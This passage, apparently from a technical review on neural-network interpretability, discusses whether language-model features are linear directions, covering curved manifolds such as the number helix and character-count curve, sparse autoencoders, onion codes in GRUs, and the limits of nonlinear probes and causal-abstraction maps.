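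The circle that Wurgaft and colleagues steered along at layer 28 appears after the model has finished the addition. So in Llama 3.1 8B, one ring identifies the day in the question, the model then calculates on different circles, and another ring arranges the possible answers. Either ring would look much the same in a plot if the model rotated along it, or if every point on it represented a time of the week.

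The evidence best supports describing the weekday in the input as seven directions in a plane. The plane can still be called a two-dimensional feature, because the definition of Engels and colleagues depends on how the seven clusters are distributed and doesn't require anything between them. Calling it a continuous variable would also require inputs that land between the days and a model that treats them as intermediate values. Nobody has yet found such inputs for weekdays.

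## What happens to the definition when representations curve?

Besides the seven weekdays, language models keep track of quantities with a hundred or more values. Several studies have found that the activations for such a quantity lie along a curve that bends through many dimensions. The curve is one-dimensional because a single number locates any point on it, but it doesn't lie along any single direction in activation space. If that number is the feature, it doesn't fit the formula of Elhage and colleagues, which requires a feature's value to multiply one fixed vector.

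### What a model gains from a bend

Suppose a network has to represent the numbers from 0 to 99 by vectors of length one. It could spread them around a circle, but neighbouring numbers would be only 0.06 apart, so a little noise could turn 41 into 42. Now add a second circle in two more dimensions that goes round once every ten numbers, and shrink both circles so that the vectors keep their length:

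φ(a) = (cos 2πa/100, sin 2πa/100, cos 2πa/10, sin 2πa/10) / √2.

The representations of neighbouring numbers are now 0.44 apart. The curve is about 45 units long instead of 6.3, although it gets no further from the origin. The table gives the cosine similarity of two representations according to the difference between their numbers.

| Difference | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circle | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | −1.00 |
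| Two circles | 0.90 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With two circles, neighbours are easier to tell apart while still being similar, but numbers ten apart become similar again. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) reports such rebounds in a language model and calls them ringing. Giving each number its own orthogonal direction would avoid them, but it would take 100 dimensions and make 41 no more similar to 42 than to 90. On a straight line, values are instead hard to tell apart, because keeping 150 of them well separated requires some vectors to be much longer than others, and normalisation then removes most of the difference in length.

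Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) point out in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that a bend also lets the next layer compute more in one step. Let z be a year, scaled to run from 0 to 1 over a century. If the activation contains only z, a linear readout can only rise or fall steadily with the year. If it contains both z and z², a linear readout can compute z − z², which is highest in the middle of the century.

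### Adding numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add whole numbers from 0 to 99. After GPT-J's first layer, one part of the activation grew steadily with the number, while other parts repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions: a itself, plus the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, this would be an ordinary helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the circle with period 10 tracks the last digit.

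To test whether the models use this shape, they gave the model an addition problem and replaced the activation at the problem's first number with the fitted vector for a different number. They measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The table shows the results for GPT-J at the best layer for each replacement.

| What replaced the activation | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The full activation for the new number | 8.34 |
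| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the linear part | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The polynomial also describes a smooth curve, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the helix's success. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. Removing the helix's dimensions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation. For some other tasks, such as dividing by 5 or multiplying by 1.5, the nine principal components worked better than the helix, so the activations probably contain information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

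In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Adding angles represented by sines and cosines requires multiplication, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and a linear map can't multiply two of its inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use an identity like this but couldn't isolate the step. Their evidence for the sum helix was weaker in Llama, which may also use other methods. But Feucht and colleagues later found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in Llama's calendar arithmetic.

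The straight line that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 is too imprecise for exact addition. Its R² is 0.997, but over that range this still leaves a typical error of about 1.6. When they added numbers by their positions on the line, fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 came out right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

GPT-J's mistakes fit a periodic code. Of its wrong numerical answers, 74% were off by exactly ten. These errors were no more common in problems that required carrying, which is evidence against another possible cause, failing to carry a digit.

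Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a helix without the numbers ending in 3, and those numbers still landed roughly where they belonged, with 93 between 89 and 95. This supports the shape of the curve but doesn't show that a point between 41 and 42 represents anything in the model. *Spokes, not a Ring* recommends testing other proposed manifolds for that kind of continuity.

### Counting the characters in a line

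Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model has to count the characters since the last one, compare the count with the width, and check whether the next word fits. This isn't straightforward, because the model receives tokens without their lengths. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in prose that they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

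When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own might suggest that the model has a direction for it. The researchers had begun with one-dimensional probes and made little progress until dictionary features led them to the curve.

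They first deleted the six-dimensional subspace, which harmed the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. They then took a prompt with a line width of 50 characters, where the last line already had 42 and the next word needed ten. In three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true character count and added the average for another count. Making this swap only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

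These edits show that the subspace matters, but not why it should contain a curve. The attention heads that compare the count with the width provide better evidence for that. Suppose a count i and a width k lie on the same circle at angles θi and θk. Such a head compares them using the dot product cos(θk − θi), which is highest when i equals k. If the head's weights first rotate the count forward by five characters, the dot product is highest when k = i + 5, so the head detects that five characters remain, whatever the width.

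A one-dimensional code can't use a dot product to detect when a line is nearly full, because the dot product would be i × k, the character count times the line width. A nearly full line with 45 of 50 characters would score 2,250, which is lower than the 3,000 for a mostly empty line with 20 of 150.

Gurnee and colleagues found several heads whose weights rotate the curve in this way by different amounts. One head produces similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain, but the heads' combined output distinguishes the two cases. Near its end, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, and both representations curve only moderately. A flat boundary fitted to the average activations predicted line breaks from real activations with an AUC of 0.91, so the final decision is close to an ordinary linear readout.

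They also used their account to design a misleading input. In records of code changes, the string "@@" can mark a new place to start counting, and some counting heads attend to it. Inserting "@@" into the prompt, where it had no such meaning, drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction.

### One variable, many dictionary entries

None of the ten dictionary features that led to the curve represents "the character count" by itself. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. At most counts, two features are active at once. Together the ten reconstruct the curve well, with slight kinks near the dictionary directions. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar hill-shaped responses in open models, and warns that automatic labels often miss what such features do in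 counting.

As with the circle of months, a dictionary reconstructs a curve more accurately by covering it in pieces. If a dictionary has k directions spaced evenly around a circle of radius one and reconstructs each point as a multiple of the nearest direction, the error is largest halfway between two directions. A point there is at an angle of π/k from each, so the error is sin(π/k). If two neighbouring directions can be active at once, the dictionary can reconstruct every point exactly, but the two coefficients can add up to as much as 1/cos(π/k).

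| Directions on the circle | Worst error with one active | Largest sum of coefficients with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

Adding directions reduces the error in the first case and the sparsity penalty in the second. But the gains shrink quickly, so a dictionary may not keep dividing the curve. In Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes learned features that covered similar ranges of counts, although some features also split by line width.

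Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. It *captures* the manifold if a small, fixed group of directions reconstructs every point on it. It *shatters* the manifold if different directions cover different regions and are rarely active together. *Dilution* lies between the two: many overlapping directions are active, and no small group is enough to reconstruct the manifold.

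They first trained dictionaries on synthetic sums of circles, spheres, helices and other shapes, varying how many directions could be active at once. The dictionaries captured the shapes best with about four active directions, shattering them with fewer and diluting them with more. They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They examined manifolds for concepts such as years, temperatures and colours, adding dictionary directions one at a time to see how many each manifold needed. The reconstructions kept improving well after the number of directions exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which indicates dilution. In the manifold for years, some features responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

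If one variable is spread across many dictionary entries, a researcher has to work out which entries belong together. Engels and colleagues had grouped entries with similar directions, but two entries that cover distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model that estimates whether activity in one entry makes activity in another more or less likely, given the remaining entries. Entries that capture a manifold together are active together, while those that shatter it exclude each other, so both kinds of relationship help identify a group. The comparison covered only three manifolds, with three entries for each, and Bhalla and colleagues describe such grouping as a workaround until dictionaries can represent curved objects directly.

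They also suggest that manifolds explain why dictionaries differ between training runs and why steering with a single dictionary entry often fails. This is plausible, since different sets of directions can cover the same curve, and pushing an activation along one direction moves it off the curve. But they didn't test how much of either problem comes from curvature.

### Definitions that allow curves

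Modell and colleagues redefine a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as years on a line or hues on a circle. The activation is still a sum, but each feature contributes ρv, where ρ measures how strongly the feature is present and v is a unit vector that depends on the feature's value. If v never changes, this is the original formula. They also assume that values and unit vectors correspond one to one and continuously, so the vectors for a range of years form an unbroken curve and those for a cycle of hues form a closed loop.

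Length along the curve is proportional to distance between the values if we also assume that values a small distance d apart have vectors with cosine similarity g(d²), where g is a smooth function that decreases from 1. Such vectors are √(2 − 2g(d²)) apart, which is approximately √(−2g′(0)) × d, and adding up many of these small steps gives the length along the curve. In the code with two circles, each step from one number to the next has a length of about 0.45 along the curve. The numbers 0 and 10 are therefore ten steps apart along the curve, even though their vectors are almost as similar as those for 0 and 1.

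Modell and colleagues tested this on GPT-2's representation of the years of the twentieth century. The years lay in almost perfect order along a curve. Distances along the curve matched a scale based on log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99, rather than the number of years between points. GPT-2 was released in 2019. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910.

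This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the logarithmic scale was chosen after the simpler one had failed. If we are free to choose the distance between values, we can define it as length along the curve, and the prediction then holds for any smooth curve. The theory needs an independent reason for choosing a distance, just as the original hypothesis needs one for choosing features.

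Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, turns the theory into a method. An ordinary probe starts with a fixed target, such as the release year z of a song. Modell's probe also looks for the targets. It first finds the function f₁(z) that a linear readout of the activation predicts best, then the best function f₂(z) that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In a second stage, it estimates the direction uₖ that each function adds to the activation. The curve is then

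φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + ….

For a circle, the functions would be a cosine and a sine. The method also keeps reading and writing directions separate, because the weights that predict fₖ do not have to point along uₖ.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B's representations of the release dates of about 29,500 songs, films and books. The best-predicted function was close to the year itself, which is the function one assumes when using an ordinary probe, but the model also represented other functions of the year linearly. Recombining the top five gave functions that roughly separated the decades. For places in the United States, the probe found a function that could be predicted from the activations better than latitude or longitude could, and many of the recombined functions picked out individual states.

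He then steered the model by adding 100 × φ(z) to its activations for various target years. In some layers, this made answers near the target year more likely, with the strongest effects at layers 8 and 14 and none from about layer 20 onward. The experiment supports a causal role for the subspace, but he didn't compare this steering with steering along a single direction for the year, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the curvature. The method also assumes that the year is independent of everything else in the text. If the older works in the sample were more often books, the fitted curve would partly represent "book". Because the method favours smooth functions, the smoothness of its curves isn't evidence that the model's representation is continuous.

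### Rays, curves and tangent spaces

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, keep ordinary directions for some features and add curved components for others:

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + p₁ + p₂ + ….

Each aᵢ is a positive number that multiplies a fixed direction cᵢ, and each pⱼ is a point on a curved manifold. They call this the weak linear representation hypothesis. Smith's weak form is only the claim that some features have directions, whereas theirs also describes the rest of the activation.

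Their test for separating the two parts uses the tangent space, the set of directions in which an activation can move without leaving the surface that activations occupy. A point on a ray can move along the ray, so its own vector lies in its tangent space, but a point on a circle centred at the origin can only move at right angles to its vector. Let c = (0, 0, 1) be an ordinary direction, and let p = (0.6, 0.8, 0) lie on a circle in the first two dimensions. The activation 2c + p is (0.6, 0.8, 2), and it can move along (0, 0, 1) or (−0.8, 0.6, 0). Projecting it onto those two directions gives the linear part, (0, 0, 2), and leaves the curved part, (0.6, 0.8, 0).

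Mackey and colleagues tried this on a small network they had trained to add modulo 53 and to reproduce a sparse list of eight numbers. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the list but reduced addition to chance, and keeping only the remainder did the reverse. A sparse autoencoder with 28 entries used 22 of them to tile the surface formed by the network's two number circles, leaving only six for the list's eight independent values.

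The separation worked so well partly because the network's curves were almost perfect circles. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing either part made intermediate results in arithmetic harder to read. Mackey and colleagues describe the projection as a heuristic that may not capture every curved component.

The test also depends on what a vector's length means. If a vector on the circle gets longer as the feature gets more intense, as Olah's definition allows, p can also move along its own direction. The tangent space then contains p, and the test classifies the circle as linear. Gurnee and colleagues interpret length this way, as the model's confidence in its count. The test therefore detects a curved feature only if the lengths of its vectors are roughly fixed.

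The definitions differ in how much of the original formula they keep:

| Account | What a feature contributes | Does a longer vector mean a stronger feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Its value times a fixed direction | Yes |
| Modell and colleagues | Its strength times a direction that depends on its value | Yes |
| Modell | A point on a manifold | Not part of the model |
| Bhalla and colleagues | A point on a ray or curved manifold | For rays |
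| Mackey and colleagues | A point on a ray or curved manifold | For rays |

All of them keep addition between features, but only the original requires every feature to have a fixed direction.

### Is a curve just several linear features?

A defender of the original definition can reply that the representation is still linear. If f₁(z), f₂(z) and so on are the features, each has its own direction, and the activation is a sum of the form the definition requires. Modell also considers manifolds compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. Mackey and colleagues cite Hindupur and colleagues, who argue that models interact with the counting manifold mainly in linear ways. The rotation that aligns the count with the width is also a linear map.

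This reply is weak as a general defence because any curve in a space of d dimensions can be written with d coordinates. It becomes informative if a few coordinates are enough and each has its own role. The helix partly meets this standard, since a model could use the properties "is even" and "ends in 7" separately. The character count meets only the first condition. Six dimensions are enough for 150 values, but none has a known meaning by itself, and the comparison with the line width depends on how they vary together.

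The coordinates can't vary freely either, because the count determines all of them. Changing one alone generally takes the activation off the curve. Addition within the feature also fails, as it does for weekdays on a circle. A researcher who treats the coordinates as independent features can reconstruct the activation correctly but predict the wrong result from an intervention.

The answer also depends on how precise a readout has to be. Lee and colleagues list the number helix as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis, but their definition lets the researcher choose a tolerance. The straight line fitted to GPT-J has a typical error of 1.6, which would be within tolerance for telling small numbers from large ones but not for adding them exactly.

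## Can a feature exist only for a nonlinear readout?

The number helix and the character count curve through several dimensions, but a linear readout still recovers much of each. An activation vector can also contain information that no linear readout can recover. The simplest example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first, x, is 1 for French texts and 0 for others, and the second, y, is 1 for legal texts and 0 for others.

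| Text | (x, y) | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| English recipe | (0, 0) | 0 |
| French recipe | (1, 0) | 1 |
| English contract | (0, 1) | 1 |
| French contract | (1, 1) | 0 |

No linear readout can compute exclusive-or, for the same reason that ruled out a linear probe for disc colour in Othello-GPT. The outputs for the first and last texts always have the same sum as the outputs for the middle two, but the sums should be 0 and 2. The best linear fit gives ½ for every text. A linear classifier with a cutoff can still get three of the four texts right, so exclusive-or would meet the definition of Lee and colleagues with a tolerance of 0.3 if the four texts were equally common.

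A readout with a single ReLU recovers it exactly:

x + y − 4 ReLU(x + y − 1.5).

A linear readout can also compute the exclusive-or of two binary coordinates x and y if the layer has a third coordinate equal to xy, because exclusive-or is x + y − 2xy. The third coordinate changes which readouts work without adding information, since x and y already determine it.

### When does the network represent it?

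If later layers use x and y only separately, for instance to choose a language and a vocabulary, the researcher's ReLU computes exclusive-or, and it would be odd to attribute the result to the network. If the next MLP contains that ReLU and the output depends on it, the network does compute exclusive-or, and the result has a direction one layer later. If the layer has the third coordinate but no later layer reads it, a linear probe will succeed even though the network doesn't use the information, so linear readability is neither necessary nor sufficient for use.

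*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for an internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. The last condition is the hardest for the two-coordinate layer to meet, because any error it makes about exclusive-or is an error about French or law. If a third coordinate stored exclusive-or, the vector for a French contract could be (1, 1, 1), which is right about French and law and wrong only about exclusive-or. This suggests that the two-coordinate layer represents French and law, and that the next layer computes exclusive-or from them.

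None of the three conditions requires linearity, however. A code that no linear readout can recover could meet all three if its values can vary independently and the network uses them.

### A sequence stored in layers

Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a code of this kind in small trained networks (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and update a single activation vector at each step. They read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then had to repeat them in order, receiving each of their own outputs as the next input.

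A GRU's gates control how much of each coordinate to overwrite at each step. In a network with 1,024 units, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which left each token in its own set of coordinates. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually together, so each token entered the vector at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the outer tokens to reach the inner ones.

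They also built a toy version in which each token's scale is 0.4 times the previous one. Take two tokens, A with the direction (1, 0) and B with the direction (0, 1). The sequence ABB becomes

1 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.56).

The first coordinate is larger, so the first token is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.56), so the second is B, and subtracting (0, 0.4) leaves (0, 0.16), so the third is B as well. This always works because the scales of all later tokens add up to less than the scale of the current one. The network needs its own outputs as inputs because they determine what to subtract.

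For sequences of three tokens, the two coordinates always add up to 1.56, so the difference between them contains all the information:

| Sequence | AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | BAA | BAB | BBA | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate minus second | 1.56 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.76 | −1.24 | −1.56 |

The sign gives the first token. The second token is A in the first, second, fifth and sixth columns, and no single cutoff separates those from the rest. Choosing another direction doesn't help, because the projection onto any direction combines all the layers of the onion, with the outermost layer contributing most.

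Changing a token in this code is easier than reading one. Adding 0.4 × (−1, 1) changes the second token from A to B whatever the other tokens are. Each such change can therefore be made by adding a fixed vector, although there is no direction along which to read the second token. The activation is a sum of the kind that Elhage and colleagues require, except that "A in first place" and "A in second place" share a direction and differ only in length.

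### Which networks relied on the onion?

To test for linear codes, Csordás and colleagues trained a rotation of the activation space and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They swapped a position's coordinates between two sequences and checked whether the network then repeated the edited sequence exactly. In a second test, they looked for a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. To test for the onion, they learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position, then replaced a token by adding the scaled difference between the new token's vector and the old token's vector. The table shows the share of edits that worked.

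| Units in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Only the networks with 48 and 64 units seem to have relied on the onion alone. At 256 units, linear subspaces for pairs of tokens worked well, and at 512 units, subspaces for single tokens did too. The smaller networks probably had too few dimensions for linear subspaces. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, which is a lot of directions to keep apart in 64 dimensions, whereas the onion needs only 30 directions at different scales.

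The onion edit also works in the largest networks, whose gates show a different pattern, so its success alone doesn't establish an onion. Its learned scales can differ between coordinates, so it can match gates that close at different times. The evidence for an onion is stronger in the small networks, because the linear edits fail there and the gates close as an onion requires. To check that the linear method wasn't simply too weak for small networks, Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit GRUs that didn't receive their own outputs, and the linear edit for pairs of tokens worked 95% of the time.

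The experiments also show that "nonlinear readout" is too broad a category. In the 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1% of the time and an ordinary MLP probe 4%. A probe that repeatedly identified the dominant token and subtracted it reached 97%. A large enough MLP could in principle reproduce nine rounds of identifying and subtracting, but the MLP trained in these experiments did not learn to.

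### Are there comparable cases in transformers?

An onion code suits a network that reads a list in order, but not one that must retrieve the fifth item first. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs, but they suspected that transformers might still use such codes because large language models have to fit a great many features into the residual stream.

Geiger, who also worked on that study, writes with Harding and Icard that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. They count the weekday circles of Engels and colleagues as multidimensional linear features. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite the same circles and the number helix as strong evidence of nonlinear encoding. The two groups disagree only about whether "linear" means a single direction or a subspace. The circles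 are much weaker counterexamples than the onion, because a linear map can recover a point's coordinates on a circle but not the second token in an onion.

### What a powerful readout can supply

A more flexible readout can find codes that a linear one misses, but it can also compute the feature itself. Suppose that every text produces a different activation vector. A readout with no limits could then identify the text from its vector and determine anything about it, such as whether it is sarcastic, even if the network were untrained. The assumption is realistic, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, if we ignore rounding.

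Researchers have known about this problem for years. Lee and colleagues point out that when Hewitt and Manning looked for syntax trees in activations in 2019, they used a linear probe to stop it from learning to parse sentences itself, not to test whether features are linear. Other researchers measured how well a probe could memorise labels, plotted its accuracy against its complexity, or used description length to penalise complicated probes. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, none of this settled how complex a probe should be.

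Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that testing for a feature by editing activations has the same weakness as probing for it, even though an edit, unlike a probe, can affect the network's output. They study causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher chooses a variable in the algorithm and trains an invertible map φ, which converts the activation vector into new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, copies those coordinates from the second run into the first, applies the inverse of φ and lets the network continue. The edit succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap.

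If φ can be any invertible function, then every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, under fairly mild assumptions. For example, different inputs must have different activations, each layer must have, for every possible output, some activation that produces it, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables. Swapping coordinates between inputs usually creates a combination that no real input produced. The inverse of φ can send this combination to any unused activation, including one that makes the network give the required answer, so φ can in effect contain a lookup table.

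### Perfect results on random networks

The experiments show that researchers can learn such maps in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Edits made through these maps worked perfectly in models of every size with random weights, although those models couldn't do the task at all.

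The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results from the start. As training went on, simpler maps became sufficient. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally, and the linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself.

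The learned maps worked on new sentences, but failed when those sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. In a different task, edits for an algorithm that stores a copy of its first input stayed at about 50% accuracy even with nonlinear maps, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will generalise.

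Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing every map makes success uninformative, while allowing only linear maps rules out codes like the onion before the experiment begins. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the feature is linear. Otherwise, a researcher has to weigh accuracy against complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so.

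### Should the permitted maps be restricted?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but argue that implementing an algorithm in this minimal sense needn't explain anything. One of their examples is close to exclusive-or. A system is given two pairs of objects and has to determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One circuit works out whether each pair matches and compares the results. Another stores whether the first pair matches but computes the final answer directly from all four objects.

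The second circuit doesn't separately store whether the second pair matches, but we can work this out by comparing the two values it does store. So with a flexible enough map, it implements the first circuit's algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* makes the general point that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't tell us where a network represents each variable.

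Geiger, Harding and Icard think the maps a researcher permits should depend on what the researcher wants to explain. A good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs, such as arrows instead of faces. The first algorithm predicts success if the system can tell whether two arrows match, but that prediction is reliable only if the system's own processing puts new objects into the right internal states. They think this partly justifies linear maps, which may be closer to how networks work, but they expect some curved representations to require other maps. Testing predictions on new inputs would detect failures like the one on unseen names.

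Allowing only linear maps doesn't guarantee a sound result either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a map can combine a direction that tracks one property with an unrelated direction that controls another. Suppose that the first coordinate is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", while the second is negative for singular verbs and positive for plural ones. Both phrases are singular, so their vectors are (−2, −1) and (2, −1), and later layers use only the second coordinate to choose the verb. Replacing the man's component along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, with the woman's adds (2, 2) to his vector and gives (0, 1), so the model prefers a plural verb. Gender then seems to control number, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

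Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a false feature for gender and verb number in Pythia 1B. They also tested a variable that other researchers had proposed, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of these problems, but rotations had failed to locate the variable, which might have meant that the model encodes it in a more complicated way. However, adding a linear map of two coordinates after the rotation was enough to find a plane in which swaps changed the tens digit as expected.

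However, problems with and without a carry differed along one direction in the plane, while moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. Deleting the plane lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Later layers can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this alone doesn't prove that the plane was unused. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues could also join the carry direction to directions that changed the answer by other amounts, which strongly suggests that the connection came from their map. Llama may not have a separate carry variable in any form. When they applied the method to real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, each sentence already lay in the region for its own output, and the two directions could line up.

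### Does the next layer read linearly?

The usual argument for privileging linear readouts is that the next layer begins with a linear map, so a single neuron in that layer can detect a feature represented as a direction. It can't detect exclusive-or on (x, y), because it can respond to "both" or "either" but not to "exactly one".

This argument depends on treating the neuron as the readout. An MLP block has a nonlinear function between two linear maps, and with the residual stream carrying x and y forward, it needs only one hidden neuron to compute their exclusive-or. Attention can combine two variables sooner, through the dot product between a query and a key. If the activation at one position stores m and the activation at another stores t, each as 1 or −1, the product mt is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ. Most transformers also apply layer normalisation before these maps, so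 even the first step isn't strictly linear.

The argument therefore favours readouts that the particular network can compute easily, and linear ones are only the easiest. A nonlinear readout can also be worth the extra computation. Garg and colleagues proved that nonlinear decoding can recover more simultaneously active features from the same number of dimensions. The small GRUs made a similar trade by running their output layer repeatedly. Each run identifies only the dominant token, but together the runs recover the whole sequence.

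### Features relative to a class of readouts

One response is to include the readout in the definition. In the condition proposed by Lee and colleagues, we can replace the linear function Wh(x) + b with any readout r from a stated class R. A layer represents a feature relative to R if some r in R satisfies

average over x from D of loss(r(h(x)), y(x)) ≤ ε.

If ε is small, the two-coordinate layer then represents exclusive-or relative to readouts with one ReLU, but not relative to linear readouts. Adding readouts to R can add features but can't remove any. If R contains every function, the layer represents everything that its activations determine, which may be everything about the input.

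The definition is useful only if the researcher has a reason for choosing R. If the question is what one neuron can respond to, R should contain linear functions with a threshold. If the question is what the next block can compute, R could contain MLPs of the same width as the model's own. For the small GRUs, R should include readouts that subtract one token at a time, because that is how those networks decode. Fixing R beforehand prevents the researcher from adding layers to a probe until it succeeds.

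The researcher also has to find out how much the readout contributes. Training the same kind of readout on a network with random weights provides a baseline, and testing it on new kinds of input, such as unseen names, shows whether it has memorised the examples. Even with both checks, the researcher still needs an intervention to show that the network uses the feature. Under this approach, a layer no longer has a single list of features, since two researchers using different classes of readout can correctly give different lists.

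### Regions instead of directions

Another approach defines features by how the network treats inputs. A ReLU network divides each layer's input space into flat-sided regions, or polytopes. All inputs in a region activate the same neurons in the following layers, so those layers apply the same linear function plus a constant to them. Inputs could then share a feature because the network handles their regions similarly, even if they don't share a direction.

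Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, summarise each region by its centroid, a vector computed by adding up the rows of the Jacobian, which has one row for each output. They propose that features are directions in the space of these centroids instead of in activation space. Lee and colleagues list an earlier version of this work, *Centroid Affinity* (2025), as a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis, but the new hypothesis still treats features as directions, though in a different space.

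Walker and colleagues train probes on centroids because centroids depend on what later layers do, whereas a probe on activations can find a direction that those layers ignore. To test whether this helps, they coloured images of clothing and varied how closely the colour matched the garment type, which a network had to identify. They report that probes on centroids were less likely than probes on activations to pick up colour when it was a spurious feature.

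Such a description can miss a feature, as exclusive-or shows. The readout with one ReLU has two regions. Where x + y is below 1.5, it computes x + y, and the centroid is (1, 1). Elsewhere it computes 6 − 3x − 3y, and the centroid is (−3, −3). The French contract has the second centroid and the other three texts have the first, so the centroids distinguish texts that are "both French and legal", the intermediate condition that this readout uses. Even a nonlinear readout can't compute exclusive-or from the centroids, because the English recipe and the French recipe have the same centroid but different exclusive-or values.

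Summing the rows of the Jacobian can also hide an effect. If an input coordinate raises one output by 1 and lowers another by 1, its entry in the centroid is zero. Rotating the output space would generally change that sum, which is a problem in a residual stream whose axes have little special meaning. For transformers, the regions are only an approximation, because transformers' nonlinear functions are mostly smooth. Centroids are more informative than activations about how a network processes an input, but their directions also depend on choices such as which later layer to treat as the output.
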